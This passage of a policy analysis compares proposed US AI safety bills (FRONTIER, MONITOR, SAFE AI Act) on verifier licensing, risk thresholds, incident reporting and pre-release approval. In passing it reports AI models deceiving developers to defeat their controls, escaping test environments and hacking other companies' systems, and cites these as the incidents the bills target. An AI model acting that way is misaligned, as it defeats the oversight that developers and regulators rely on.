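Supporters see this flexibility as the bill's main strength. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington policy group, praises the bill for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law and for using the expertise and competitive incentives of private specialists. Obernolte, quoted by Ripon Advance, argues that Congress must keep pace with AI without undermining innovation. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supported the bill's June predecessor, compared verification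 to an independent crash test. That comparison is generous, since crash tests work because engineers know roughly how cars crash, as Guha and colleagues pointed out.

Congress would still leave verifiers with the very hard question of whether a model's risk is acceptable. The bill defines risk as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Catastrophic risk is the risk that the model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways.

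Suppose a model brings benefits worth $1 billion a year, and the only disaster at issue would cost $1 trillion. The model is acceptable if it adds less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of that disaster each year. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters and scientists for the chance of an outbreak of roughly this size, the middle half of their first answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Those answers were about the whole world's risk, not one model's. But if two verifiers disagreed as much about a model, both could apply the definition correctly and still reach opposite decisions. One would put the expected loss at $50 million a year and accept the model, and the other would put it at $10 billion and reject the model.

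Some parts of the definition are easier to apply. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, which gives testers a rough comparison group, since they would have to ask what a model adds to a library or a search engine. However, the definition counts only single incidents. A model that helped criminals steal $2 million from each of a thousand companies would do $2 billion of damage without necessarily meeting the definition.

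The bill also relies on verifiers' results to show which verifiers are good. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out not to be acceptably safe. When the danger is a rare disaster, this will hardly ever come to light. If the models one verifier had approved carried a combined 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 97% chance of ten years without one, and the verifier's record would look perfect. A verifier is also immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

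Near misses could provide more frequent evidence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require no harm: theft of or tampering with a model, loss of control over it, and deception by the model that defeats its developer's controls. The commentary also criticizes the bill for letting officials see a great deal but act only on large events. The incident reports could still improve the tests. If a verifier had called a company's controls sound a month before a model got around them, the Under Secretary would have a reason to doubt the verifier's methods.

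Officials could also order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If they did this regularly, they would learn how often two verifiers agree about the same model. The government institutes have not yet established this for their own tests. Outside scientists would see less, because companies could redact the public reports to protect trade secrets and security.

Verifiers would face commercial pressure because developers choose which verifier to hire. Before 2008, banks similarly paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules, and the GAO would report every year on whether verifiers are still independent. The rules may prevent open favouritism, but they would have less effect on the choice of methods, because a developer could honestly prefer a verifier whose benchmarks its models happen to pass.

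### When verification would start

The bill would require a very large developer to hire a verifier within one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first licence then took another six months, developers could wait until the end of 2028 to hire a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. Thierer and Chilson estimate that a model lasts 10 to 15 months, so at least two generations of models would have passed by then.

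The duty would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed nobody. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that models reach an acceptable level of safety. A strict official who had read the research on AI testing might conclude that no plan can ensure this, and so grant no licences. A more lenient official would license plans built on unproven tests, and companies could then cite the test results as proof of safety. Either way, developers could keep releasing models.

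Even a fully working system would not give verifiers a veto. Developers must publish a report on each new model before or when they release it. The bill lists fines of up to $1 million a day for a very large developer that fails to hire a verifier, denies it access or does not answer its reports. It lists no such fine for a developer that answers on time but leaves the danger in place.

The Secretary of Commerce could intervene only when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and would have to give written reasons and state what would end the order. The department would first have to apply any relevant methods it had published to the model and include the results, but it could act without them if it had published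 none. This arrangement is sensible for an emergency because officials can act on evidence such as an actual escape, which needs no benchmark to interpret, but must still use good methods once they have them.

Two other choices in the bill may leave some dangerous models or their developers outside the system. Officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power and money, more of those models could fall outside the law. A developer must also meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a company that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not count even as a large developer.

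The bill's official summary, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), lists three sets of rules with 180-day deadlines: the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and the kinds of change to a model that require a new risk report. The Under Secretary's office would start with no staff and have about six months to write these rules, whereas the FDA took more than seven years after the 1962 law to write a lasting definition of a good trial.

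Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, makes the same criticism in its title. The July text creates the post of Under Secretary in its list of definitions. It charges developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of running a public register of large developers. The June draft would have made CAISI responsible for licensing verifiers and authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. That would be ten times what Congress allotted in 2024, and it seems the more realistic plan for such a difficult job.

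Groups representing industry, civil society and labour had already opposed that draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In October a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators leaked to the press. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the leaked draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is under existing law.

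Trahan has since issued a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal involvement. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision still relies on verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards, but it leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Stronger state laws could also matter for the testing science, because if a state required a different test, its results could be compared with the federal ones.

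### Approval before release

In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations asked for mandatory safety standards written by the government and for independent evaluations before companies deploy models, even internally (ARI, 2026). They wrote that when openness is voluntary, companies decide how far it goes.

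Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced in a news release on 3 December, comes closest to drug licensing because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations to test models, so their work would take the place of the clinical trials in a drug application.

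In September, Senator Schiff called for legislation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He argued that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves, and that researchers were losing control of AI agents. He singled out a proposal to put independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate risks and report them.

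MONITOR depends more than FRONTIER on what verifiers can measure, since an unclear result would keep a model off the market instead of letting it through. Officials would soon have to decide how much doubt to accept, because almost no verifier could rule out a catastrophe.

A developer would have a motive to fund better tests if it had to argue for approval, but it has none when an official can stop the model without naming a standard.

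### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, alongside the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. They published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December (the date Targeted News Service gives for Beyer's release). The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

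| Question | FRONTIER Act, July text | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| What must happen before release? | The developer publishes a report | The developer obtains approval | The model meets government standards |

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Maloy says more mildly that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework". Beyer was still asking experts to comment on the text.

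Government evaluators who worked inside a company could overcome the limited access that has held back outside testers such as METR, which had to judge Claude Mythos 5.2 partly from a questionnaire and an interview. They could watch the model being used and ask for another test the same day. American bank examiners already work this way inside the largest banks. The arrangement would also train reviewers, who would see far more models and more failed tests than they could from published reports.

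Evaluators would risk adopting the company's point of view. They would depend on its engineers for explanations, and some would hope to work there later, as some FDA reviewers did in Kelsey's time. Even with good access, they would not know which outcome to measure if no endpoint had been established.

The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be much easier to enforce than limits on capability, because inspectors can count chips and hours. Limiting capability requires a reliable scale, which the Epoch index shows is hard to build.

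Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three bills but see timing as its biggest problem, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. CAISI would need some of that time to hire people and write standards, and the Institute for Security and Technology's argument about sequence suggests that a law that took effect immediately would require evaluations nobody could yet perform. But a delay would not by itself produce the methods, and Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline after having almost two years.

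An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have used the waiting period for testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025) proposed a federal testing programme whose results would help Congress design permanent oversight. Developers would have had to take part before releasing advanced models, but the programme's first task was to collect evidence. SAFE could likewise send evaluators into companies before the findings had legal consequences, so that the standards could draw on a year or more of tests on real models.

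Under SAFE as drafted, the Secretary of Commerce's power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately, about a year and a half before the standards for judging models took effect.
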